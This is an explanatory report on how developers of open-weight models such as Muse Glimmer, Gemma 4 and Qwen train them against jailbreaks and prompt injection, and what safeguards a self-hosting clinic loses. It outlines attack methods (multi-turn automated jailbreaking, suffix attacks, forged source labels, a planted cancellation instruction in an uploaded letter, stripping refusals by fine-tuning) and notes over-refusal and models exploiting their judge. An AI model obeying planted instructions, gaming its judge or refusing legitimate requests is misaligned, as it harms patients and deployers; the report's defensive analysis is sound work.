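# Safety training in open-weight models and what it leaves to those who deploy them

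## What a deployer receives when it downloads a model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Meta, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba all publish such models, and businesses use them to build products such as customer-service chatbots, contract readers and coding assistants. Before release, the developer usually trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to resist attempts to trick it. After release, the developer cannot control the copies. A deployer, meaning anyone who uses a copy in a product or service, starts with the protection that training provided and has to add any other safeguards.

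### Weights, base models and instruction-tuned models

A deployer mostly downloads numbers called weights. A language model is a network of simple computing units, and its weights set how strongly each unit acts on the next. To answer a question, a program turns the text into numbers, runs them through the network to get the next fragment of a word, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, has about 30 billion parameters. According to Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, they fill a 16.8-gigabyte file in compressed form, small enough for a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's training, tests, limits and intended use.

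Most developers who release a model's weights keep the training data and training code private, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls most of these models open-weight rather than open source. The deployer can run and alter the weights, but it cannot look up which examples taught the model to refuse.

The developer sets the values of the weights in stages. In pre-training, it runs the network over a very large body of text, often with images and audio, and training software adjusts the weights each time the network predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The sample request on the download page of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, a base model, is "Once upon a time,". Post-training then turns the base model into an instruction-tuned one, which answers questions and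 follows directions. The developer trains it further on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and rewards good outputs while penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). Most safety training happens during post-training, though developers also filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data. The stages are less distinct in practice. Verdict reported that Meta added a phase between the two for Muse Glimmer, and that the model's pre-training already imitated the outputs of a larger Meta model, Muse Spark.

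Google publishes Gemma 4 in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, whose names differ only by the suffix "-it". Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes aligning the fine-tuned models with Google's content policies. For the base models, Google mentions only data filtering. The benchmark table on the base model's page shows the instruction-tuned version's scores, so a hurried deployer could see good results and download a model to which they do not apply.

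### One question, two routes

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot on its website. Patients will ask it about opening hours, how to prepare for a blood test and what the leaflet in a medicine box means. The chatbot can also explain specialists' letters that patients upload, and it can book or cancel appointments in the clinic's calendar, but it does not diagnose. The clinic prefers to run a model on its own server because patients' messages then stay in the building and it pays no fee per question. Hugging Face, the site from which most people download open models, recommended Muse Glimmer for the same two reasons in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also gives these reasons for expecting open models to matter in global health, but it excludes diagnosis and treatment from the intended uses.

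Late one night a patient asks how many of her sleeping tablets she can safely take at once.

With a closed service, where the developer keeps the weights and sells access, her question goes from the clinic's website to the provider's servers under the clinic's account. A filter there may check it for signs of danger before it reaches the model. The model drafts an answer, which a second filter may check before it is sent back. The provider can watch for patterns of abuse across all its customers and suspend an account that breaks its rules. If the model proves faulty, the provider can replace it for everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o. OpenAI went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that an April 2025 update made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm.

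On the clinic's own server, the website passes the question to the model and shows the patient the model's reply. Whether the reply is careful depends on the weights and on any instructions the clinic has written. The difference from OpenAI's paid service is easy to overlook, because the software that runs Muse Glimmer locally accepts requests in the same format. A clinic could switch from OpenAI's service to the local model by changing little more than an address in its code, and it would see no error message about what it had lost.

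The clinic has lost four safeguards. No filter checks what comes in or goes out. Nobody bans a user who spends an evening trying to trick the chatbot, unless the clinic can recognise him and does it itself. Nobody outside the clinic watches for misuse, a consequence of the privacy it wanted. And the clinic does not receive fixes automatically. For example, early Muse Glimmer files had a fault in the template that arranges a conversation into the form the model saw in training, and this could leave contradictory settings in the prompt. Meta corrected the template and asked people with the older files to download them again, but a deployer who never revisits the download page still runs the old one. A fix for a safety flaw would reach deployers in the same way. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that updates to open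 weights work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them.

Meta recommends deploying Muse Glimmer as one part of a system with additional guardrails, and OpenAI warns that businesses that deploy its open-weight models will in some contexts need extra safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. Google ran its safety tests of Gemma 4 without filters, so the results, which it reports in words and not in figures, apply to the model people download. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Muse Glimmer together with input and output filters, which a clinic that installs only the weights would not have.

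Casper and colleagues point out that jailbreaks, which are user inputs that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse, also work on closed models. A closed service is therefore not guaranteed to be safe, but it has more places where somebody might catch the failure.

### Who does what

Several parties can stand between the training run and the patient. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, the outcome of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, divides them into model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers. In plainer terms, and with the end user added:

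| Role | What it does | In the clinic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and releases the weights | Meta |
| Modifier | Changes the weights after release | A software contractor, if it trains the model further on the clinic's old correspondence |
| Host | Runs a released model on its own servers and sells access | Nobody, as long as the clinic uses its own server |
| Deployer | Puts the model to use in a product or service | The clinic |
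| End user | Uses the product | The patient |

The roles overlap. A clinic that does its own fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, is both modifier and deployer. A clinic that rents the model from a host may get some of the missing layers back, since a host can monitor use much as an application developer can. But the host may not vouch for the model. NVIDIA offers Muse Glimmer on its servers but states in *Muse Glimmer 30B* that it neither owns nor developed the model. In its documentation, *Muse Glimmer*, it tells deployers to run safety evaluations for their own use case and add guardrails. Partnership on AI warns that responsibilities can be neglected when this many parties are involved. The law has its own definitions of these roles, and the EU's AI Act uses "deployer" more narrowly than this report does.

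### Exposure and attack success rate

How much the missing layers matter depends on the deployer's exposure, which is the likelihood and severity of the harm it faces when its model does something it should not. For the clinic, that harm might be an injured patient, a breach of confidentiality or a lawsuit. Tse and colleagues also assess risk by likelihood and severity, and they take the setting into account because a model's risk can change a great deal while its abilities stay the same. The same model that explains letters to patients could sort a publisher's archive, with far less at stake.

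Attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed, is narrower and easier to measure. It means little without knowing which attack the testers used, how many tries they allowed and who or what judged the outcome. Meta reports rates of 28.4% for Muse Glimmer, 25.6% for Gemma 4 31B and 40.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on a test of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the model reads divert it from its user's task. Meta's table does not give the number of tries. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts.

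If tries were independent and each succeeded with probability p, an attacker with k tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 50% success rate over ten tries would then correspond to about 7% on a single try, while a rate of 28.4% on a single try would grow to about 96% over ten. Real tries are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some requests fail on every attempt. Even so, the size of these differences is reason enough not to compare published rates without knowing how many tries each one allowed.

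An attack success rate also doesn't translate directly into a deployer's exposure. Getting the chatbot to write a rude poem and getting it to reveal another patient's letter each count as one success. The rate doesn't include wrong answers to ordinary questions, such as a patient asking about her tablets.

### Three threats

People speak of the safety of an open model failing in three quite different situations.

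One is an outside attack, which harms the deployer directly. Someone with no control over the clinic's copy of the model attacks it through the product's normal inputs. He may type a jailbreak into the chat window, or plant a prompt injection, such as an instruction to cancel appointments, in a letter that a patient then uploads in good faith.

Accidental weakening starts inside the clinic, when the contractor fine-tunes the model on ten years of polite, harmless correspondence to make it sound like the reception desk. The model becomes less likely to refuse. Tse and colleagues cite research in which benign, commonly used datasets had this effect. Partnership on AI distinguishes reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed action, from intentional misuse, and wants product-safety policy to address both. This threat also affects the deployer directly, and it is harder to notice because,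 without an attack, nobody has a reason to look.

Some people who hold a model's weights deliberately change them so that the model no longer refuses. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of these "uncensored" variants are available on Hugging Face, and that hundreds appeared for OpenAI's gpt-oss after its release. A person without technical skill can download one. These variants are a danger to the public, and someone may well use one to write a fraudulent email that reaches the clinic. But they do not change the clinic's own copy of the model. The clinic would run a stripped variant only if it installed one by mistake, or if an intruder got into its server and swapped the file.

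Confusing outside attack with deliberate removal leads to errors in both directions. Casper and colleagues write that users with access to an open model can trivially disable the filters around it. That is true of someone who holds the weights, but the clinic's patients reach the model only through the website and cannot switch off a filter on the clinic's server. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates external safeguards as easy to disable, yet useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and useful to developers who build them into products. The opposite error is to treat a test of deliberate modification as reassurance about outside attack. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to make it as dangerous as it could in biology and cyberattack, and concluded that the result stayed below its "High" capability threshold. This is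 evidence about what a malicious modifier could do with the weights, but a clinic learns almost nothing from it about whether a patient can talk its chatbot into something it shouldn't do.

Anyone who wants to attack the clinic's chatbot can download the same model and test attacks on it privately, as many times as they like. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious actors may be able to use open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models. In the clinic's case, the downloaded model is nearly identical to the target.

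### From the developer's training to the deployer's protection

A clinic manager who reads that the developer trained the model against attacks may conclude that the clinic is protected. The step looks short, but it needs four premises:

1. The developer trained the model against attacks.
2. The training covers the attacks this deployer will meet.
3. The effect of the training survives the changes the deployer makes.
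4. The deployer can check all this.

Some evidence supports the first premise for Muse Glimmer. Meta lists resistance to prompt injection among the subjects of its safety training, and nearly all leading models undergo adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to make a model fail, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It is less certain that the training covers the clinic's letters, since Meta has never seen them and says its testing could not cover all scenarios. Whether the training survives fine-tuning by the contractor is an open question, because the fine-tuning happens after all of Meta's tests. The premise about checking differs from the others because the training could protect the clinic even if this premise were false. But if the clinic can't tell that it is protected, the manager has only been lucky and has no more reason to rely on the model than before.

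## How adversarial training works

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model fail, then adjust its weights so that it fails on them less often. When a developer reports having trained a model against attacks, the value of that training depends on how widely the developer searched and what the model learned from the inputs found.

Ordinary safety fine-tuning does not include a search for failures. The developer collects harmful requests in plain wording, such as how to forge a prescription, pairs each with a refusal or a careful answer, and trains the model on the pairs. When developers use red teaming only as a test, testers look for failures and report them, but the model's weights don't change. Filtering pre-training data happens earlier than either and limits what the model learns, whereas adversarial training mostly leaves that knowledge in place and changes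 when the model will use it.

Some researchers use the term "adversarial training" more strictly. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, distinguish it from fine-tuning on a ready-made collection of attacks, because nobody adapts those attacks to the model as it changes. A developer may use the term in either sense, and neither covers attackers who change the model's weights.

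### The min-max objective

The idea comes from image recognition. A network that classifies pictures well can go badly wrong when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what a network would have to achieve to resist every such alteration:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) from D of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

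- θ stands for the model's weights, which the developer can change.
- (x, y) is an example drawn from the data D: here, a picture x and its correct label y.
- δ is the change an attacker makes to the input, and S is the set of changes open to the attacker.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output for the altered input x + δ gets further from y.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For each example, the attacker picks the change from S that does the most damage. The developer then picks the weights that minimize this worst-case damage on average.

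Suppose a model may receive the same request in three phrasings. With weights A its losses are 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, and with weights B they are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Training that minimizes the average loss selects A (0.73 against 0.90). An attacker who can choose the phrasing will choose the one with the highest loss, so min-max training minimizes that loss and selects B (1.0 against 2.0).

If the loss is small for every change in S, no attack in S can succeed, but this guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside S. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by a small fixed amount. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network still classified 89% of handwritten digits correctly, while their network for small colour photographs classified 46% correctly.

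### Why language models only approximate it

A word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can, so an attacker looking for the worst input has to try combinations of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 ways to add twenty of them to the end of a prompt. Developers therefore use searches that find a bad input, but not necessarily the worst one. Even these searches are slow. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, one widely used search has to run the model hundreds of thousands of times to produce a single attack.

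It is also unclear what S should contain. For images, it makes sense to limit the attacker to slight pixel changes, because the picture still shows the same thing. Someone attacking the clinic's chatbot, however, can rephrase a request, translate it, spread it over a long conversation or hide it in a letter. Nobody has defined an S that covers all of these and that a computer can search.

A prompt also has no single correct answer to measure the loss against, so researchers usually substitute an example of a good answer and an example of a bad one. Xhonneux and colleagues describe a loss with three parts. A "toward" part falls as the good answer becomes more likely under attack, an "away" part falls as the bad answer becomes less likely, and a "utility" part keeps normal answers to normal questions likely. The search is then for the input that makes that particular bad answer most likely.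 This is narrower than the true worst case, since the model might misbehave in a way that nobody wrote down.

Averaging over examples brings back some of the problem the max was meant to solve, because a model may withstand most attacks in the training set but fail badly on a few, and the average can hide those failures. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives each attack a weight that grows exponentially with its loss. In the simplest setting, losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0 would get weights of about 12%, 12% and 77%, instead of a third each. On one 7-billion-parameter model, this weighting cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44% to 21%.

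### The attack-and-retrain loop

In practice developers work towards the objective in rounds:

1. They collect attacks from human testers, public collections and earlier models, or have software generate new ones.
2. They run the attacks on the current model, and a person or a second model judges which ones succeeded.
3. They write or generate a good response for each success.
4. They train the model on these examples, mixed with older attacks and ordinary requests.
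5. They attack the new version and start again.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this loop, mostly on models that classify text, for instance as spam or legitimate email. Each round added 200 new attacks to a pool, and the next round of training used 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. The loop is easier to run on a classifier than on a chatbot because a classifier has right and wrong answers.

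The fifth step is necessary because the attacks in the pool worked on weights that no longer exist. Attacks from an earlier generation of models can be even less informative. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models, some differing only in random settings. The jailbreak template that worked best on one model was also the best on another in 67% of pairs that shared a pre-training run, but in only 27% of pairs pre-trained separately on the same data with different random seeds. A looser comparison gives more reason to keep old collections of attacks, since the prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from another run only about 7% less often.

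It is hard to judge whether adversarial training has worked, because a language model draws its answers at random from a range of possibilities. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested models that refused all 100 harmful requests in a set when they gave only their likeliest answer. Among Mistral 7B's likely alternative answers, harmful ones had a total probability of about 0.21, compared with 0.004 for two Qwen models. A developer who checks only the likeliest answer to each prompt would record the same clean result for all of these models and might leave Mistral's weakness out of the next round of training.

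A more recent design trains the attacker and defender at the same time. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model write attacks and respond to them, and rewarded it for success in each role. An attacker trained against a fixed model came to use one tactic in 86% of its attacks. When the defender kept improving, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks.

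### One training example, three methods

Training can use the good response in step 3 in different ways. In one hypothetical attack, a user tells a medical assistant that he is an inspector testing the system and orders it to display another patient's diagnosis. A good response declines and explains how patients can ask for their own records, while a bad one displays the diagnosis.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on attacks paired with good answers, which raises the probability of each token in those answers. If the model gives the first token of an answer a probability of 0.2, the loss on that token is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. When the probability reaches 0.6, the loss falls to about 0.5. The method is simple and stable, but the loss does not include bad answers, and the result can be no better than the answers the developer wrote. In the experiments of Xhonneux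 and colleagues, the safe answer was always the same one-line apology, which would be a poor reply to a confused patient.

Preference optimisation uses both answers. The developer marks one as preferred, and training widens the gap between them, measured against the model as it was at the start:

h = ln(p_good / p_good at the start) − ln(p_bad / p_bad at the start)

Before training, h is 0. If training doubles the probability of declining and halves the probability of displaying the diagnosis, h rises to ln 4, or about 1.4. In the variant that Xhonneux and colleagues adapted for adversarial training, the loss is the squared distance between h and a target. With a target of 2, this change reduces the loss from 4 to about 0.4. The loss rises again if h goes above 2, so training is less likely to move the model far from its starting point.

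In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers itself, with none supplied by the developer, and a judge, usually another model, scores them. Liu and colleagues score safety and refusal separately. If each score is +1 or −1, an answer that declines the inspector's order gets +2 for being harmless and refusing a harmful request. Displaying the diagnosis gets −2. A vague answer about how clinics store records gets 0, since it is harmless but not a refusal. Suppose the model writes two refusals, one disclosure and one vague answer. The average score is 0.5, and training makes answers that score above it more likely and those below it less likely. The model can discover good answers that nobody wrote, but it can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Liu and colleagues checked for this by testing with judges they had not used in training, and found that most of the improvement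 remained.

### Training against changes inside the model

Because searching through text is so slow, many researchers instead attack embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model first turns tokens into. Unlike words, these numbers can change by small amounts, so the developer can again define S precisely, as every change to an embedding up to a fixed size. Software computes which direction makes the bad answer more likely, moves the embeddings a little that way, and repeats the process. Xhonneux and colleagues did this ten times per example. The altered embeddings usually match no text that anyone could type, but training on them still reduced the success of attacks made of real text, and used about 299 times less computation than an earlier method that searched for text attacks.

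Other versions change the activations, the numbers that pass between the network's deeper layers. One removes an internal signal that the model uses to recognise harmful requests and trains the model to refuse without it. *Steering Beyond the Support* simulates the activations of a jailbroken model without using any known jailbreak. *MixAT* (2025) combines text attacks with altered embeddings, so the model also trains on prompts an attacker could actually send.

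Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation of why this carries over to text. They prove an upper limit on a model's error under attack, and this limit falls as the changes allowed during training get larger. The proof helps explain the experimental results, but it covers only simplified transformers that solve regression problems, so it doesn't guarantee the same for a chatbot.

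### Reasoning about rules, and ignoring planted instructions

A developer can also train a model to work from a written safety policy. In deliberative alignment, a model receives a prompt with the relevant rules and writes out its reasoning before it answers. The developer keeps the good examples and trains the model to produce the same reasoning without the rules in the prompt. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, with a judge that has access to the policy. For the false inspector, the reasoning might note that typing a job title does not prove the user holds that job, and that the policy forbids disclosure in any case. Developers hope the model will apply the rules to tricks that did not appear in training, where a memorised refusal might fail.

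Reasoning can help the model answer harmless requests too. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B without a reasoning step, it complied with 53% of harmless prompts written to look like attacks, compared with 94% when they included the step. On a Qwen model the gain was just two percentage points, so the benefit depends heavily on the model.

Prompt injection calls for different training because the planted instruction may be harmless in other contexts. A patient may reasonably ask the clinic's chatbot to cancel Thursday's appointment, but the chatbot shouldn't obey the same instruction when it appears in an uploaded letter. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by their source. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes the usual ranking, in which the model should trust instructions from the deployer and the user more than text from tools or documents. A training example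 for the clinic would pair a request to explain a letter containing the planted instruction with an answer that explains the letter without canceling the appointment. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a dataset made for this kind of training.

The model has to rely on labels in its input to tell where each piece of text came from, and attackers can forge those labels. *When Context Gets Root* cites attacks that make a tool's output look as if it came from a more trusted source.

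### Over-refusal

The easiest way for a model to withstand every attack is to refuse everything. The clinic's patient who asked about her sleeping tablets needs the dose on the leaflet and a warning about exceeding it, but her question shares most of its words with one from somebody planning an overdose. A model trained on many questions of the second kind, all paired with refusals, may refuse hers too. Refusing a legitimate request is called over-refusal, and for a business it is a product failure.

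Adversarial training can make over-refusal much worse. Zhang and colleagues cut the average attack success rate on one version of Llama 3 8B to zero, but its score on 40 simple harmless queries dropped to 65%. Liu and colleagues used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, to test a model trained against altered activations. The model complied with 0.4% of the prompts, compared with 92% before the training. An attack success rate published without an over-refusal figure is therefore little help in judging whether a model is fit for use.

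The over-refusal figure can also mislead. Xhonneux and colleagues found that earlier evaluations had used the model's conversation template when testing safety but not when testing usefulness. With the template on, as it would be in any real chatbot, one adversarially trained model often refused innocent requests.

Developers add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training mix so that models aren't rewarded for refusing everything. Half of Liu and colleagues' starting prompts were harmless, and many of these had a harmful counterpart. A request for a program that reads public government files, for instance, was matched with a request for one that deletes them. The attacker was also rewarded whenever it got the defender to refuse a harmless prompt. Models trained this way complied on XSTest as often as before or slightly more, while attacks succeeded less often, so some over-refusal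 comes from crude training and can be avoided. But better training has not always removed the trade-off between robustness and over-refusal, and the most robust model in the next set of experiments also refused more harmless prompts.

### Whether the training carries over to new attacks

A deployer will mostly meet attacks that the developer never saw. The best reason to expect protection anyway is that jailbreaks that look very different may work the same way inside the model. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, have found that many jailbreaks suppress the same signal of harmfulness. If jailbreaks do share this mechanism, strengthening the link between that signal and refusal would help against all those that use it, including ones nobody has invented yet.

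Some recent results suggest that models can learn to resist attacks without training on examples of every kind. The method in *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a network that determine which earlier words affect the next one. When trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding two families of jailbreaks to the training raised that only to 96.6%. The method adjusts a small part of the model, so the result may not hold for full safety training. The models that Liu and colleagues trained through self-play also became more resistant to three automated attack methods that adapt to their target, although the strongest, which works over several turns of conversation, still succeeded between 62% and 80% of the time.

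Liu and colleagues also prove that if self-play reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. They acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. In the proof, an answer is safe if the judge approves it, so the defender could still give harmful answers that the judge fails to catch.

One criticism of adversarial training is that it minimises the loss on a few hundred or a few thousand harmful prompts, while the deployer cares about the loss over everything people might write. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that existing methods prepare a model well for small changes around each training prompt but leave large areas of ordinary language uncovered. This would explain why a model can resist an elaborate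 computer-generated attack but comply with a harmful request rephrased in the past tense.

The main experiment by Hu and colleagues is the most direct test of the disagreement. They took three adversarially trained versions of Llama 3 8B, on which four known attack methods succeeded at most 15% of the time. Then they tried a method that starts from a harmful answer and works backwards to natural-sounding prompts likely to produce it. It succeeded on between 77% and 94% of the harmful requests. After they added such prompts to the training, at least one of the five methods still succeeded on 36% of requests. This model complied with 46% of XSTest prompts, compared with 66% for the original. The improvement is good evidence for broader training data, but weaker evidence of protection against new attacks, because the training prompts and the hardest test came from the same technique. When they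 trained on those prompts without also altering the embeddings, one of the older attacks succeeded 88% of the time.

Other experiments also found that training protected models against some attacks but not others. Howe and colleagues trained models against adversarial text added at the end of a prompt. The protection extended to a weaker attack that also added text at the end, and larger models kept most of it when the text moved a little earlier. No model kept much protection when the text moved to the beginning. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared a Qwen model with a version that had received extra safety training through reinforcement learning. Attacks in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt succeeded 75% of the time against the version with extra training, down from 98%, but the success rate of attacks that use the weights to compute a suffix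 rose from 36% to 67%.

Much of the disagreement is about how new an attack has to be to get past adversarial training. The training often protects against a new wording of a familiar trick, because the wording is close enough to the training data. An attacker who keeps adjusting to the model's answers will move away from the attacks the training covered. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports this pattern for three closed Anthropic models. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successful attacks adapted step by step. Robustness also didn't always improve from one version to the next.

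Adaptive attackers matter more for open-weight models because they can practise on a downloaded copy. Howe and colleagues found that when attacker and developer both doubled their compute, the attacker gained an advantage at every model size tested, though a smaller one on larger models. They assumed that the developer keeps training the model, but the developer stopped training the copy on the clinic's server when it was released.

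## What Meta, Google and other developers do and disclose

The clinic's manager cannot inspect the training that shaped a downloaded model and has to rely mostly on the developer's documents. To show that it trained a model against attacks, a developer would have to state which attacks it used and whether it searched for new ones as the model changed. It would also have to publish how often attacks succeeded against the finished model and how often the model refused harmless requests. Meta disclosed more of this for Llama 2 in 2023 than in its 2026 model card for Muse Glimmer.

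### Meta's Llama models

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the attack-and-retrain loop. Annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, along with safe answers to them, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the pairs. Meta then used reinforcement learning, with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. More than 350 people took part in red teaming, and Meta used what they found in further training. It measured progress by the number of successful attacks a tester could write in an hour, which fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The figure depends on the testers' skill, but unlike a test with a fixed list of prompts, it reflects people's ability to change tactics when an attack fails.

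Meta used software to generate some of the adversarial prompts for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024). It also trained the model on borderline prompts with helpful answers, and tracked false refusals as well as violations.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that it was using an automated attacker called GOAT. The method, introduced in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024), gives a language model a harmful goal and a set of known jailbreak techniques. The model then talks to the target over several turns, reasoning before each message about which technique to try next. Given ten attempts per goal, GOAT succeeded on 97% of goals against Llama 3.1. Meta presented it as a way to test more widely and find weaknesses sooner, and wrote in general terms that data from its testing went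 back into post-training. The announcement gave no success rate for GOAT against Llama 4, so deployers could not tell from it how well the new model resisted these attacks.

### How Meta trained Muse Glimmer

Hugging Face dates the release of Muse Glimmer to August 10, 2026. In the model card, Meta lists three kinds of safety training.

One method is supervised fine-tuning on selected examples of correct behaviour. Meta built Glimmer to act as an agent, which uses tools and carries out tasks with several steps, so some examples concern permissions, planted instructions and the limits of its tools. Meta's card does not include the examples. In the clinic's case, a permission example might have a patient ask the chatbot to sort out two clashing appointments. The correct response would be to ask her which one to cancel before changing the calendar.

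Meta also used reinforcement learning, with rewards that penalise violations of its policies and favour helpful answers to legitimate requests. How cautious this makes a model depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a helpful answer to a legitimate request earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a harmful answer loses w points. If a request has probability q of being harmful, answering it earns (1 − q) − wq on average, which is better than refusing only when q is below 1/(1 + w). With w = 1, the model should answer any request that is more likely to be legitimate than harmful. With w = 9, it should refuse once the probability of harm passes 10%. If the patient's question about her sleeping tablets has a 15% chance of coming from someone planning an overdose, the model should answer her if w = 1 and refuse if w = 9. A real reward could also favour a careful answer over either a refusal or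 an ordinary answer. Meta does not give the penalty in the card, or name the judge that decides what counts as a violation.

The rest of the training concerns privacy. Meta generated artificial examples to teach the model to recognise sensitive information, share only what a task needs, and do the work on the local machine where possible. The approach draws on a theory called contextual integrity, which holds that whether it is appropriate to share a fact depends on who receives it and for what purpose. For example, a clinic may send a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

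Glimmer's training includes examples of prompt injection, so it counts as adversarial training in the broad sense, but perhaps not in the stricter one. In the model card, Meta does not mention repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and it uses "adversarial" to describe test data. It also does not say how many training examples there were or where the attacks in them came from. The premise that the developer trained the model against attacks is therefore true of Glimmer, but that training could have involved anything from a few hundred stock examples to months of searching for attacks.

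### What Meta tested and published for Glimmer

Meta evaluated Glimmer mainly on four subjects: harmful content, risks from acting as an agent, privacy, and catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. The general benchmark table in Glimmer's model card has two safety rows, for prompt injection and privacy, and none for harmful content. The card doesn't give the rates at which Glimmer refuses dangerous requests, gives in to jailbreaks, or refuses reasonable questions from patients, though Meta refers readers to a separate report for more detail on its evaluations.

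The privacy result is a useful check on how far a description of training can be relied on. The test, CI Memories, gives a model personal information about a user and a task that requires some of it. A violation is the disclosure of information that doesn't belong in that setting, and coverage is the share of the necessary information that the model passes on.

| Model | Violations (lower is better) | Coverage (higher is better) |
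|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| Muse Glimmer | 26.4 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 53.4 | 66.9 |

Glimmer had dedicated privacy training but still had more than twice as many violations as Gemma, whose developer describes no such training. Gemma had fewer violations partly because it shared less information overall, including information the task required. Glimmer had half as many violations as Qwen, with almost the same coverage of the required information. The privacy training may well have helped, but nobody outside Meta can tell by how much without a score for Glimmer from before that training.

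The published scores also apply to particular settings. Meta measured them with the model's reasoning strength on "high", but a clinic that wants faster replies can turn it down to "low", for which the table gives no scores. The clinic would probably run one of the compressed versions. Meta found that compression lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2% or 1.0% across 15 common benchmarks, depending on the version, but a model can remain almost as accurate on mathematics questions and still respond differently to a borderline request. Meta also trained Glimmer on more than 100 languages without evaluating it in all of them, which matters to a clinic whose patients write in several.

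Meta tells deployers to build evaluation datasets for their own use case and to carry out safety testing and tuning for their application and languages. When the model can take real actions, Meta recommends safeguards such as having a person confirm any that cannot be undone. Meta does not intend Glimmer for people under 18, and makes deployers responsible for assessing and reducing the risks if minors may use their system. A clinic that treats teenagers, for example, would have to do this before launching its chatbot.

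### What Glimmer may have learned from Muse Spark

Meta made Glimmer by distillation, training it to imitate Muse Spark, the larger model behind the Meta AI assistant. A student model that imitates its teacher's answers to harmful requests may pick up some of the teacher's caution without separate training, but it may also pick up weaknesses. The card doesn't compare how the two models respond to attacks, but Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, gives some indication of what Glimmer could have inherited.

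Muse Spark resisted requests for help with cyberattacks better than its competitors, with an attack success rate of 9.0%, compared with 31.7% to 59.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did less well against a language model that kept adapting its jailbreaks over several turns, which succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, 37.6% against GPT-5.4, 31.7% against Claude and 81.7% against Gemini. On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time against Muse Spark and no more than 3.0% of the time against any of the other three. Meta acknowledged these gaps and called them active areas of research across the industry.

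The report is more than 150 pages long, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, on the next version, runs to more than 100. Both models were closed when Meta published the reports. The report on the original Muse Spark gives false refusal rates of 8.0% on one general test and 11.0% on harmless cybersecurity requests, so Meta measures over-refusal and is willing to publish the results. Glimmer's card, which people download with the model, gives no such rates, although people who run a model without Meta's help need them most.

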